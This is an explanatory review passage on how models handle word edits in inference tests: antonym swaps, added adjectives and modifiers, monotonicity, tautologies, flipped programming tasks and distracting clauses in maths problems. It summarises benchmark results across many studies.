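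Newer models did much better on a test that allows ties. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) used 50 items that compare a claim with the same claim plus a second one ("*A*" and "*A* and *B*"). Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, rated the combination as more probable in 0% to 10% of cases. The same models were less reliable on 96 items where evidence accumulated over several steps, each of which should have moved the probability in the same direction. They broke that pattern 27% to 47% of the time. Adding an explicit *and* is perhaps the easiest way to make a claim more specific, since the shorter claim is visibly part of the longer one, which is not the case when a word is replaced with a hypernym.

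The result also depends on whether the model sees both claims. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models about future events and checked the answers against three rules of probability, including the one about general and specific claims. When each question had its own chat, the models broke the rules in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When related questions shared a chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. A model that can see its earlier answer can adjust the next one to fit. A single chat therefore tests whether the model can apply the rule, while separate chats test whether its estimates follow the rule without that help. There were only ten cases for each rule, so the rates are uncertain.

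*Latent Coherence* (2026) suggests that such inconsistencies matter in practice. It tested seven frontier models on a related rule, the law of total probability. Under this law, an event's probability must equal the average of its probabilities in each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between the models, and persistent incoherence on an item was a sign that the model's answer was wrong.

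Familiar test items can hide these failures. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known problem of this type in 1983. People read a description of a woman and often judge that she is more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than to have the job. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports tests of a model called Jev on this problem and an edited version of it. Jev was right all 500 times on the original and wrong all 500 times on the edited version, whichever answer was listed first. It had probably learned the answer to the famous problem without learning the rule behind it. Jev's answers were stable across repetitions, but the tests covered only one problem, so they don't show how often the model would fail on others.

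## Replacing a word with its opposite

Antonym edits fall outside the monotonicity calculus, so they need their own rule. TextFlint labels every swap "contradiction", but this label is often wrong, because words can be opposites in different ways and because two sentences with opposite words may be about different things.

### Complementary, gradable and reversed opposites

*Complementary* opposites, such as *dead* and *alive*, leave no middle ground. An animal must be exactly one of the two, so "not dead" implies "alive".

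*Gradable* opposites, such as *tall* and *short*, lie towards the two ends of a scale. Nobody is both tall and short by the same standard, but many people are neither. "Tall" therefore gives "not short", but "not tall" doesn't give "short". *A CCG-based Compositional Semantics and Inference System for Comparatives* (2019) represents such pairs with two thresholds on one scale. Let *h* be a person's height, *t* the threshold for *tall* and *s* the threshold for *short*:

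- the person is tall if *h* ≥ *t*
- the person is short if *h* ≤ *s*.

If *s* is lower than *t*, the words exclude each other, and anyone whose height is between the thresholds is neither. The thresholds depend on what the adjective describes, so a large mouse can be called a small animal without contradiction.

*Reversals*, which linguists usually call converses, are pairs such as *buy* and *sell* that describe the same event from two sides. If Ann bought a dog from Bob, then Bob sold a dog to Ann, so a program preserves the meaning if it changes the verb and swaps the two people. If it leaves the people in place, it produces "Ann sold a dog to Bob", which describes a different transaction that may also have happened.

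| Kind | Example | Can both words apply? | Can neither apply? | Does *not* with one word give the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | *dead*, *alive* | no | no | yes |
| Gradable | *tall*, *short* | no | yes | no |
| Reversal | *buy*, *sell* | yes | yes | no |

The first row holds only for things that the words can sensibly describe. Every whole number is odd or even, for example, but a dog is neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) traces this point to Aristotle, who separated opposites with a middle, such as *black* and *white*, from those without one, such as *odd* and *even*.

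WordNet lists all these pairs as antonyms without recording their kind, so a program has to get that information elsewhere. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) prompts a language model with definitions of several kinds of antonym, based on whether other words lie between the opposites. The model picks a pair of the requested kind, writes a search query and a passage using one of the words, and replaces it with the other.

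### Whether both sentences describe the same event

"A child saw a small dog" and "A child saw a large dog" conflict only if they describe the same event, with the same child and the same dog. The sentences about boats sinking in two oceans likewise conflict only if they describe the same event.

MacCartney and Manning's *An extended model of natural logic* gives a method for computing such labels that adds relations of exclusion to the monotonicity calculus. Two expressions are in *alternation* if they can't both apply but neither has to, like *small* and *large*. They are in *negation* if exactly one of them applies, like *present* and *absent*. The method starts with the relation between the two words and works out how each quantifier changes it.

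Alternation between two words rarely carries over to the sentences that contain them. *Some* and *no* both remove it, leaving the two sentences independent of each other. *Every* preserves it only in its second argument. The table is based on these rules and on the assumption that there is at least one child, but not on the assumption that the two sentences describe the same event.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
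|---|---|---|
| A child saw a small dog | A child saw a large dog | neutral |
| No child saw a small dog | No child saw a large dog | neutral |
| Every child was early | Every child was late | contradiction |
| No child was early | No child was late | neutral (they may all have been on time) |
| No child was present | No child was absent | contradiction |

The last two rows have different labels only because something can be neither *early* nor *late* but must be either *present* or *absent*. A program that checks the quantifier but not the kind of opposite would mislabel one of them.

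SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event changes the first row to a contradiction. Bowman and colleagues argue that without this convention, contradictions arise only between sweeping universal claims. They also note that the convention makes "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no single event fits both descriptions. The convention is more natural for photo captions, since a worker can assume that a dog in the caption is the only dog in the photo.

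The convention doesn't change the second row. The premise that no child saw a small dog doesn't introduce a dog that the hypothesis could refer back to, and both sentences are true if no child saw any dog. A test generator can avoid relying on the convention by editing sentences about a named individual. "Rex is small" contradicts "Rex is large" with or without the convention, as long as both sentences are about the same Rex at the same time.

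### Negation together with an opposite

Adding *not* as well as swapping in an opposite can restore the original meaning. MacCartney and Manning calculate the result by joining the relations that the two edits produce:

- For complementary opposites, negation joined with negation gives equivalence. "Ann was present" and "Ann was not absent" entail each other.
- For gradable opposites, alternation joined with negation gives entailment in one direction. "Ann is tall" entails "Ann is not short", but the swapped pair is neutral.

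The position of *not* affects whether the original sentence entails the edited one. "A child saw a small dog" entails "A child saw a dog that was not large" but not "A child did not see a large dog", because the child may have seen a large one too. An edit can also change the quantifier instead of adding *not*. "Every child was present" means the same as "No child was absent", whereas "Every child was early" entails "No child was late" but not the reverse.

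Gradable opposites behave like reversals in comparatives, because comparatives don't depend on the thresholds for counting as "tall" or "short". For example, "Ann is taller than Bob" and "Bob is shorter than Ann" entail each other.

People don't always interpret negated adjectives in this strict way. In *Not unreasonable* (Tessler and Franke, 2020), participants read a short description of someone and placed that person on a scale between two extremes. When the opposites were separate words, average ratings rose from *short* to *not tall* to *not short* to *tall*, the order expected from the two thresholds. When the opposite was made with a prefix, participants who saw one description at a time rated *unhappy* and *not happy* about the same.

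An annotator may decide that "Ann is unhappy" follows from "Ann is not happy", though the strict label is neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tendency to strengthen a negated word into its opposite. Leaving out pairs formed with a prefix, such as "happy" and "unhappy", should reduce the problem, and the prompt in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* includes an instruction to avoid them.

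### The antonym test of Naik and colleagues

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) built the best-known test with a pure contradiction rule in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They had examined 100 mistakes that a leading model made on MultiNLI and found that 5% involved a missed antonym. They then wrote a program to generate such examples in bulk. Like TextFlint's operator, it finds an antonym with the Lesk algorithm and WordNet, then pairs the original sentence with the edited one as a contradiction. It treats each premise and hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set as a separate sentence and replaces only nouns and adjectives.

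This gave 1,561 pairs from the matched genres and 1,734 from the mismatched ones. In the published example, "I love the Cinderella story" becomes "I hate the Cinderella story". The rule covers only nouns and adjectives, but *love* is a verb here, so the program may have misclassified it as a noun.

Naik and colleagues tested six models. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) later tested three transformers on the same items. The table lists four of the original six models, including the highest and lowest scorers, followed by the three transformers.

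| Model | MultiNLI (matched) | Antonyms (matched) | Antonyms (mismatched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 63.5% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| BiLSTM | 70.2% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| Model whose mistakes Naik and colleagues examined | 74.2% | 15.1% | 19.3% |
| Best of the six on antonyms | 71.3% | 36.4% | 32.8% |
| BERT | 86.0% | 64.6% | 59.2% |
| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 63.9% | 59.2% |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 74.7% | 70.9% |

Guessing would score 33%, and five of the six original models scored much lower. The likely reason is again word overlap, which often led the model Naik and colleagues examined to answer "entailment". A low score could mean that a model hasn't learned that *love* and *hate* are opposites, or that changing a single word has little effect on its answer.

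A high score is also ambiguous, because a model that always answers "contradiction" gets every item right. The test needs a control in which a synonym replaces the word and the correct label is entailment. *oLMpics* (2019) has a similar control in a fill-in-the-blank test, where a model chooses between *not* and *very* in sentences such as "He was … fast, he was very slow". The correct answer is *not* for the half of the word pairs that are antonyms and *very* for the half that are synonyms.

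Some of the labels are also wrong. Naik and colleagues note that a swap may not produce a contradiction in sentences about beliefs or possibilities, in metaphors, and in conversation. One of their examples is "They can change the tone of people's voice yes", where the program replaced *yes* with *no*. MultiNLI also has no photo to tie the two sentences to one scene. In a check of 100 pairs, annotators accepted the contradiction label for 86, so even a perfect model might score only about 86%. Wrong labels could then account for about 14 of the 35 points that BERT lost on the matched items, and the other 21 or so would be real mistakes.

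### One-word replacements in SNLI captions

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) made each hypothesis by replacing one word in a premise from SNLI's training data. A synonym or hypernym was meant to produce an entailment, and an opposite or incompatible word a contradiction. Every new word also occurs in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain a model's failure. Crowd workers then judged each pair, and the majority judgment became its label.

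The test has 8,193 pairs: 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs. Only 1,853 pairs come from the two antonym categories. Most of the other contradictions swap words of the same kind, such as two colors (*red* and *blue*) or two countries (*Mexico* and *Peru*).

Many of these labels rely on the same-event convention. "The man is holding a saxophone" contradicts "The man is holding an electric guitar" only if a caption would have mentioned both instruments had he been holding both. The workers sometimes applied the convention inconsistently. *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites a caption about a woman surrounded by onions, eggs, tomatoes, beans "and many other things". Replacing *tomatoes* with *carrots* is labelled neutral, but replacing it with *pumpkins* is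 labelled contradiction.

The next table gives the results for models trained on SNLI. KIM is a version of ESIM with added information from WordNet. The WordNet lookup labels each example using only the relation between the old word and the new one. The antonym column combines the two antonym categories.

| Model | SNLI | New test | Antonyms | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | 46.7% | 97.5% |
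| Residual encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | 61.9% | 86.1% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 72.0% | 99.7% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% | 83.6% | 92.1% |
| WordNet lookup | not reported | 85.8% | 95.1% | 70.5% |

The overall score is a poor guide, because a model that always answered "contradiction" would get 87.4%, more than any row in the table. The last two columns are more useful, because that model would fail on the synonyms and a model that ignored the changed word would fail on the antonyms. ESIM did well on synonyms and got most antonyms right, so it was sensitive to the difference, though it often missed an antonym.

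ESIM's accuracy on contradictions depended heavily on its training data. For each pair of words, Glockner and colleagues counted the training contradictions that had one word in the premise and the other in the hypothesis.

| Training contradictions with the word pair | ESIM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

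ESIM seems to have learned many of these pairs one at a time. It scored 96.1% on colours, which are common in photo captions, and 3.3% on planets, which are rare. Common pairs may also be easier for other reasons, so repetition may not account for the whole difference. Adding MultiNLI to the training set did raise ESIM's overall score from 65.6% to 74.9%.

Word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in these models, probably made the task harder. Opposites often get similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts. Decomposable Attention, which doesn't adjust its vectors during training, scored 46.2% on contradictions when the two words had moderately similar vectors and 20.2% when the vectors were most similar.

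### What pretraining changed

BERT and models based on it nearly solved this test. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019) reports scores of 92.2% for the smaller version of BERT and 94.2% for the larger. MT-DNN, which adds training on several language tasks to BERT, scored 94.8%. Glockner and colleagues had estimated human performance at 94.1%.

Chien and Kalita trained their models on MultiNLI, which could have given them an advantage over the SNLI-trained ESIM. But when Li, Liu and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI, it correctly labelled 93% of the contradictions and 98% of the entailments. The improvement therefore came mainly from BERT itself, most likely from its pretraining on large amounts of ordinary text. Its high scores on both labels also rule out a simple bias towards "contradiction".

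Pretraining and WordNet seem to supply partly different knowledge. BERT missed a swap of *inside* and *outside* that KIM got right, while KIM missed *sun-lit* and *moon-lit*, a pair that WordNet doesn't contain. Li, Liu and colleagues report that BERT got 56.1% of Naik and colleagues' matched antonym items right and KIM got 49.1%, with at least one of the two right on 65.2%.

BERT scores over 90% on one test and about 60% on the other. Glockner and colleagues had people check every pair and removed ungrammatical sentences, while Naik and colleagues kept whatever the program produced. The sentences Naik and colleagues used also come from more varied text than photo captions. The gap may be due as much to the quality of the items as to BERT's knowledge of opposites.

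Direct evidence on newer models is scarce. *Language models are not naysayers* found that models from the time of GPT-3 performed close to chance when asked whether two words were synonyms or antonyms. The question format was probably part of the difficulty, since BERT succeeded after further training on its task. More recent studies of single-word changes are mostly about programming.

### Flipping a word in a programming task

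When an edit reverses the meaning of a task, a model's output should change, so an unchanged output is a fault. *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text* (Singh, Singh and Vatsal, 2024) lists antonym swaps, along with spelling mistakes and scanning errors, as edits that are supposed to preserve meaning. It counts a model as robust if the model's numerical representation of the text hardly changes. By that measure, a model that failed to distinguish a good film from a bad one would look robust.

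In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited 50 programming problems from the website LeetCode by changing single words, for example *max* to *min*, and gave the edited problems to six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then ran the resulting programs on the tests for the *original* problems. A program that still passed had solved the old task, so they correctly counted a failure as a sign that the model had adapted. By this measure, the models adapted in 54% of cases.

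The function name also affected the results. LeetCode supplies a name for the function the model has to write, and that name often describes the original task. With a neutral name, the share of programs that passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. If the instructions contain *min* but the function name contains *max*, the prompt is contradictory, so some of the failures to adapt may have been reasonable guesses about which word was the mistake.

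The 54% is difficult to interpret for several other reasons:

- A program can fail the old tests because it is simply wrong. The models failed about 8% to 15% of the problems even before any edit.
- A correct program for the new task can pass the old tests if the edit doesn't affect their answers.
- Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the edits. Its instructions were to replace exactly one word in a way that subtly changed the problem, and they didn't ask for an opposite.
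- The edits accumulated, up to ten per problem, and the figure averages over all the steps. Fewer programs passed the old tests as the changes built up, so the models probably adapted less often after a single edit than the average suggests.

Ismailov and Asanova also conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are less sensitive to these edits than ordinary models. But for the word flips, the difference was only 1.6 percentage points and was not statistically significant.

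In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid the grading problem by editing the solution first. Their program changes one piece of logic in a correct solution, then writes a new task description and new tests to match. Four programmers reviewed the results. Logic reversals, the type of change closest to an antonym swap, account for 68 of the 378 tasks based on MBPP+, a set of simple Python problems.

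They measure failure to adapt with an index:

*index* = *S* × max(0, 1 − *A*<sub>new</sub> / *A*<sub>old</sub>)

*S* is the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between the model's new answers and the old solutions. *A*<sub>old</sub> and *A*<sub>new</sub> are the model's accuracy on the original and rewritten tasks. The index is high only if accuracy falls and the new answers still resemble the old solutions. For example, if accuracy drops from 80% to 60%, a relative drop of 0.25, and the similarity is 0.8, the index is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

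The smallest general-purpose Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had an index of 0.11 on logic reversals. The four models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters scored between 0 and 0.007, so their accuracy hardly fell. Specialised coding versions did slightly worse, and the largest scored 0.036. On BigCodeBench, a set of harder problems, the index for all types of change combined stayed well above zero even for the largest models.

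These Qwen models are generally weaker than the six that Ismailov and Asanova tested, but they seem to have handled reversals much better. The simpler problems and the matching tests probably explain part of this, and the rewritten descriptions may have made the change more obvious than a single swapped word would. Both studies used models from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer models may well adapt more often.

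## Adding a modifier

Unlike swapping in an antonym, adding an adjective, adverb, phrase or clause usually makes an expression more specific, so the label table gives the correct answer. Researchers also add irrelevant material to test whether it changes a model's answer. The correct answer should stay the same, as when they append "and true is true" to a sentence or add an unneeded number to a maths problem.

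### When the longer sentence follows from the shorter one

"No child saw a dog" entails "No child saw a small dog", although the hypothesis is longer than the premise and adds a detail. Both features tend to occur with the label "neutral" in SNLI, so a model that has learned this pattern will wrongly label the pair neutral. The same model will correctly label "A child saw a dog" and "A child saw a small dog" neutral, so a test needs both polarities to reveal the shortcut.

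The modifier also has to be restrictive. "No child saw a dog" entails "No child saw a dog that was asleep", but "No child saw Rex" doesn't entail "No child saw Rex, who was asleep", because the clause after the comma adds the claim that Rex was asleep.

### Four classes of adjective

The label table relies on an adjective narrowing its noun, so that everything the longer phrase describes is also an example of the noun. Some adjectives don't narrow the noun in this way.

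| Class | Example | What the phrase applies to | Narrows the noun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersective | *red car* | things that are both red and cars | yes |
| Subsective | *small elephant*, *skilful surgeon* | some elephants or surgeons, by a standard that depends on the noun | yes |
| Privative | *fake gun* | things that are not guns | no |
| Non-committal | *alleged thief* | people who may or may not be thieves | no |

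The terms for modifiers vary. In *Compositional Entailment in Adjective-Nouns*, Pavlick calls *red* subsective because red cars are a subset of cars, and contrasts it with *pretend*, because a pretend car is not a car.

Privative adjectives such as "fake" and non-committal ones such as "alleged" produce wrong labels in downward positions. "No child saw a gun" doesn't entail "No child saw a fake gun", and "No officer arrested a thief" doesn't entail "No officer arrested an alleged thief", but the label table marks both as entailment. Deleting the adjective in an upward position causes the same problem, because a child who saw a fake gun may not have seen a gun. A program can keep a list of adjectives to avoid, though an adjective's class sometimes depends on the noun. For example, a fake watch may tell the time, and some people would call it a watch.

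Subsective adjectives are safe to add, but they cause trouble if the program also replaces the noun with a hypernym. Let *s*(*N*) be the largest size that still counts as small for an *N*:

- *x* is a small elephant if *x* is an elephant and its size is at most *s*(elephant)
- *x* is a small animal if *x* is an animal and its size is at most *s*(animal).

A small elephant is by definition an elephant, and so an animal. But *s*(elephant) is much larger than *s*(animal), so a three-tonne elephant can be a small elephant without being a small animal. "A child saw a small elephant" therefore doesn't entail "A child saw a small animal". With *skilful*, the noun determines which skill is judged as well as how much of it is required. A skilful surgeon is a surgeon, but if she also plays the piano, she needn't be a skilful pianist.

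### How people judge an added adjective

Pavlick and Callison-Burch (2016), in *Most babies are little and most problems are huge*, tested the narrowing assumption on ordinary text. They distinguished five relations between a noun and the same noun with an adjective. Adding the adjective and deleting it give a different pair of labels for each relation, here for upward positions:

| The phrase with the adjective is… | Example | Label after adding it | Label after deleting it |
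|---|---|---|---|
| narrower than the noun | *brown dog* | neutral | entailment |
| the same | *entire universe* | entailment | entailment |
| broader | *possible solution* | entailment | neutral |
| independent | *alleged criminal* | neutral | neutral |
| incompatible | *former senator* | contradiction | contradiction |

The paper's table swaps the two labels for narrower and broader phrases, apparently by mistake, since the paper's text agrees with the version here.

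Pavlick and Callison-Burch took sentences from news, photo captions, internet forums and fiction. In each source they chose the 100 nouns with the widest variety of adjectives and the ten most common adjectives for each noun. They inserted each adjective into three sentences where the noun had none, skipping sentences with obvious downward operators such as *not* and *every*. Crowd workers rated each pair of original and modified sentences from 1 (definite contradiction) to 5 (definite entailment). The researchers removed pairs that made no sense or that workers disagreed on, leaving 5,560 pairs.

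In photo captions, the adjective narrowed the noun in the vast majority of cases. In forum posts, 36% of the phrases meant the same with the adjective as without it. People would add an adjective that describes a typical example of the noun, such as *sandy* for a beach or *little* for a baby. They also assumed that a problem is huge and an answer correct unless told otherwise. The same adjective can contradict the original phrase when the noun is different. For example, someone who has control doesn't have *little* control. Sometimes the rest of the sentence implies the adjective, as with *deadly* for an attack that killed at least 12 civilians.

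About 5% of the pairs fitted none of the five relations. For example, when people were told that President Bush was going to Michigan to talk about the economy, they judged that he would *not* be talking about the Japanese economy. But when they were told that he would be talking about the Japanese economy, they agreed that he would be talking about the economy.

These ratings measure what is likely, but the labels in the table depend on what must be true. A beach can consist of pebbles, so "neutral" is still the strict label for adding *sandy*. But a model trained on human judgments may predict "entailment", and it would be harsh to count this as a mistake. A program can avoid most of these disputes by adding adjectives such as *brown*, which are neither typical of the noun nor implied by the context.

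Starting from sentences where the noun never had an adjective also helps. In a pilot study, Pavlick and Callison-Burch deleted original adjectives from sentences, then asked people whether the full sentence followed from the shortened one. People said yes more often than they did for newly added adjectives, because the context often implied the missing word. For example, a sentence about investor confidence in the U.S. system is clearly about the financial system.

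The researchers turned their data into a test called AddOne, in which a model decides whether a sentence with one added adjective follows from the original. About 85% of the 387 test items are non-entailments, so always giving that answer scores about 85%. The best system they tried, a recurrent neural network, scored 87%. Giving each adjective its most common label from the training data scored 92%, and people scored 93%. A system could therefore nearly match people by memorising the usual label for each adjective, without using the noun or the rest of the sentence.

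### Adjectives and language models

*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* used AddOne and two other tests on twelve models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Code Llama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families. It tested a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and a larger model from each family.

The second test, PLANE, covers three kinds of inference, from *red car* to *car*, from *red car* to *vehicle*, and from *red car* to *red vehicle*. The last kind fails for *small elephant*, because a small elephant is not a small animal. In the third test, CompComb, which has 45 sets of words, the model must choose which of two compounds is closer in meaning to a noun. For *coat*, the choice is between *trenchcoat* and *turncoat*, which means a traitor.

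| Test | Measure | Lowest score | Highest score | Score without any understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddOne | weighted F1 | 12.6 | 78.5 | 78.5 (always "non-entailment") |
| PLANE | weighted F1 | 33.3 | 42.7 | 33.3 (always the same answer) |
| CompComb | accuracy | 45.2% | 95.6% | 50% (guessing) |

The last column is a calculation, not a published result. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the labels according to how common each label is. If a model always gives the same answer, and that answer is right for a share *p* of the items, its precision on that label is *p* and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Its F1 on the other label is 0, so the weighted score is 2*p*²/(1 + *p*). With *p* = 330/387 for AddOne, this gives 78.49, the same score as three of the models. For PLANE, assuming an even split between labels, it gives 33.33, the same score as five of the models.

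This changes how to read the study's main finding, that instruction training and greater size often made models worse. On AddOne, Llama 2 7B fell from 78.0 to 18.0 after instruction training. The base model probably answered "non-entailment" nearly every time, and the instruction-trained one probably answered "entailment" most of the time. Neither score is evidence that the model understood adjectives, so the drop isn't good evidence that it lost any understanding.

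The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states. These beat a random baseline in every family, and the researchers conclude that the models represent how adjectives and nouns combine but often fail to use this information. The AddOne result has a simpler explanation, because the adjective alone nearly determines the label and a classifier could do well if the internal state merely records which adjective was in the sentence. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

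### MED

Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues had people write the modifiers in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019), so that the sentences would be more natural and varied than ones generated by a program. They took sentences from the Parallel Meaning Bank, marked the polarity of each phrase with Hu and Moss's ccg2mono, and underlined one phrase. Crowd workers then made that phrase more specific, following instructions that suggested adding a modifier, adding something with *and*, or using a hyponym. One worker changed "I never had a girlfriend before" to "I never had a girlfriend taller than me before".

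The calculus determined the label, which was entailment in a downward position and non-entailment in an upward one, so the workers didn't need to know about polarity. Three other workers checked each pair, and the researchers kept only those where all three agreed with the computed label. They also added swapped versions of pairs where the swap reverses the label, and 1,314 items from linguistics papers and older test sets. The finished set, MED, has 5,382 pairs: 1,820 upward, 3,270 downward and 292 non-monotone.

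| Model | Training data | Upward | Downward | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | none | 65.5% | 63.3% | 50.4% |
| BiMPM | SNLI | 53.5% | 57.6% | 54.6% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 71.1% | 45.2% | 53.8% |
| KIM | SNLI | 78.8% | 30.3% | 48.0% |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 82.7% | 22.8% | 44.7% |
| BERT | MultiNLI and HELP | 76.0% | 70.3% | 71.6% |

No model trained only on SNLI or MultiNLI reached 55% overall, and all of them did worse on downward items than always answering "entailment" would. Models that did better on upward items tended to do worse on downward ones.

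Modifiers were harder for BERT than hypernyms. Of the downward items, 2,793 don't depend on relations between words, so most of them presumably add or remove a modifier. BERT trained on MultiNLI got 18.8% of these right, compared with 46.1% of the downward items that do depend on word relations.

BERT could have failed by treating every position as upward or by rejecting any hypothesis that added words. Both rules give the same answers for modifiers, but not for *or*, because adding an alternative makes a phrase longer and more general. For example, "Every man sang" entails "Every man sang or danced", but the second rule would reject this inference.

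| Added word | Position | Which sentence entails the other? | BERT with MultiNLI | BERT with MultiNLI and HELP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *and* | upward | the longer entails the shorter | 94.3% | 88.0% |
| *and* | downward | the shorter entails the longer | 24.5% | 40.6% |
| *or* | upward | the shorter entails the longer | 4.2% | 32.3% |
| *or* | downward | the longer entails the shorter | 80.4% | 40.6% |

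A model that treated every position as upward would have done well in the third row, where BERT scored 4.2%. BERT did well only where the longer sentence entails the shorter one, so it seems to have relied on the added words rather than the polarity.

Training on HELP corrected many of BERT's answers on downward items, but its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 28.7% on the 240 MED items where two downward operators cancel. For example, "Every cook who is not a tall man ran" entails "Every cook who is not a man ran". BERT had apparently learned to reverse its answer when a sentence contained a downward operator, but not that a second one reverses it back.

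BERT also seems to have missed the difference between *few* and *a few*. Every model got the same 394 items wrong, and 148 of those involved *few*. When Yanaka and colleagues replaced *few* with *a few* in these 148 items, which makes the position upward, BERT's answers stayed the same.

### "And true is true"

To make additions that should leave the answer unchanged, Naik and colleagues used tautologies, which are statements that are true in every situation. If *T* is a tautology, then "*p* and *T*" is true in exactly the same situations as the premise *p*, so it has the same relation to the hypothesis *h*. The same holds for adding *T* to *h*. The edit therefore preserves all three labels, and the program doesn't need to parse the sentence or work out any polarity.

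Three tests add text to examples from the MultiNLI development set. The first adds "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis, and the second adds "and false is not true" there instead. The third adds "and true is true" five times to the end of every premise. The table gives accuracy on the matched genres.

| Model | MultiNLI | "True is true" | "False is not true" | "True is true" five times in the premise |
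|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 63.5% | 53.6% | 43.7% | 48.0% |
| BiLSTM | 70.2% | 57.0% | 51.4% | 49.7% |
| Model whose mistakes Naik and colleagues examined | 74.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 48.2% |
| Best of the six on these tests | 73.7% | 58.3% | 52.4% | 63.7% |
| Average of all six | 70.5% | 53.3% | 47.2% | 52.8% |

The odd wording didn't confuse people much. Their labels matched the gold labels for 91% of the items with "true is true" in the hypothesis and 85% of those with the long premise.

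Naik and colleagues included *not* because models often take it as a sign of contradiction, but the added phrases led the models to wrongly answer "neutral" more often, not "contradiction". With "true is true", wrong "neutral" answers made up 83.2% of the BiLSTM's mistakes, compared with 38.5% on ordinary MultiNLI. This is probably because the extra words reduced the overlap between the two sentences, which the models had used as a sign of entailment. All six models did worse with "false is not true" than with "true is true". The word *not* may have contributed, but the phrase is also one word longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of *not*.

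Retraining taught the BiLSTM to ignore only the exact phrase it had been trained on. After training on items with "and false is not true", it scored 68.9% on the test with that phrase, but 49.0% when the phrase was "green is not red".

### Irrelevant clauses in maths problems

Hardly anyone writes "and true is true" outside a test, so failures on it may matter little in practice. Irrelevant details in maths problems are more natural, but each one must be checked to make sure it doesn't change the answer. A tautology doesn't need this check because it is irrelevant by logic alone.

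An added detail can make a problem odd without changing its answer, as in an example in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) from earlier work by Freda Shi and colleagues. The original problem asks how old Jessica is now, given that she is six years older than Claire and Claire will be 20 in two years. The answer is 24. The edited version adds that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. This doesn't affect the answer, but it implies that he was 12 at the time and became a father at 14. If a model hesitates over the edited problem, the cause may be this oddity rather than distraction.

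The best-known test of this kind is GSM-NoOp, by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, who reported drops in accuracy of up to 65% from a single irrelevant clause. They didn't release the data, so Qu and Gomes (2026) built their own version for *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each problem outline. Qu and Gomes picked one that looked relevant but didn't affect the calculation, and a program filled in different names and numbers.

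They also made control versions with harmless filler of the same length. One kind of filler repeats the numbers from the irrelevant clause in a context where they plainly don't matter, and the other has no numbers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models reasoned step by step.

| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler without numbers | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
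| Filler with the same numbers | −5.2 | −7.6 | −2.1 |
| Irrelevant clause that looks relevant | −17.1 | −30.3 | −15.6 |
| Relevant clause that requires one more calculation | −3.8 | −9.8 | −4.0 |

Extra length alone had almost no effect, and extra numbers had a small one. Most of the loss occurred because the added clause seemed relevant. The last row is perhaps the most informative, because a clause that added a step to the solution hurt performance much less than one that should not have affected the answer. The models could handle another step but had trouble deciding which information to use.

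Experiments on Llama's internal states support this. Qu and Gomes copied the model's representation of a question with harmless filler into a run on the distracted version. Up to layer 22 of 80, this fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it had little effect. Other experiments suggested that these layers determine which calculations the model performs. Doubling the output of 134 attention heads (components that move information between words) in these layers corrected 51% of the wrong answers. Doubling the output of randomly chosen heads elsewhere corrected 19%, so part of the gain came simply from disturbing the model.

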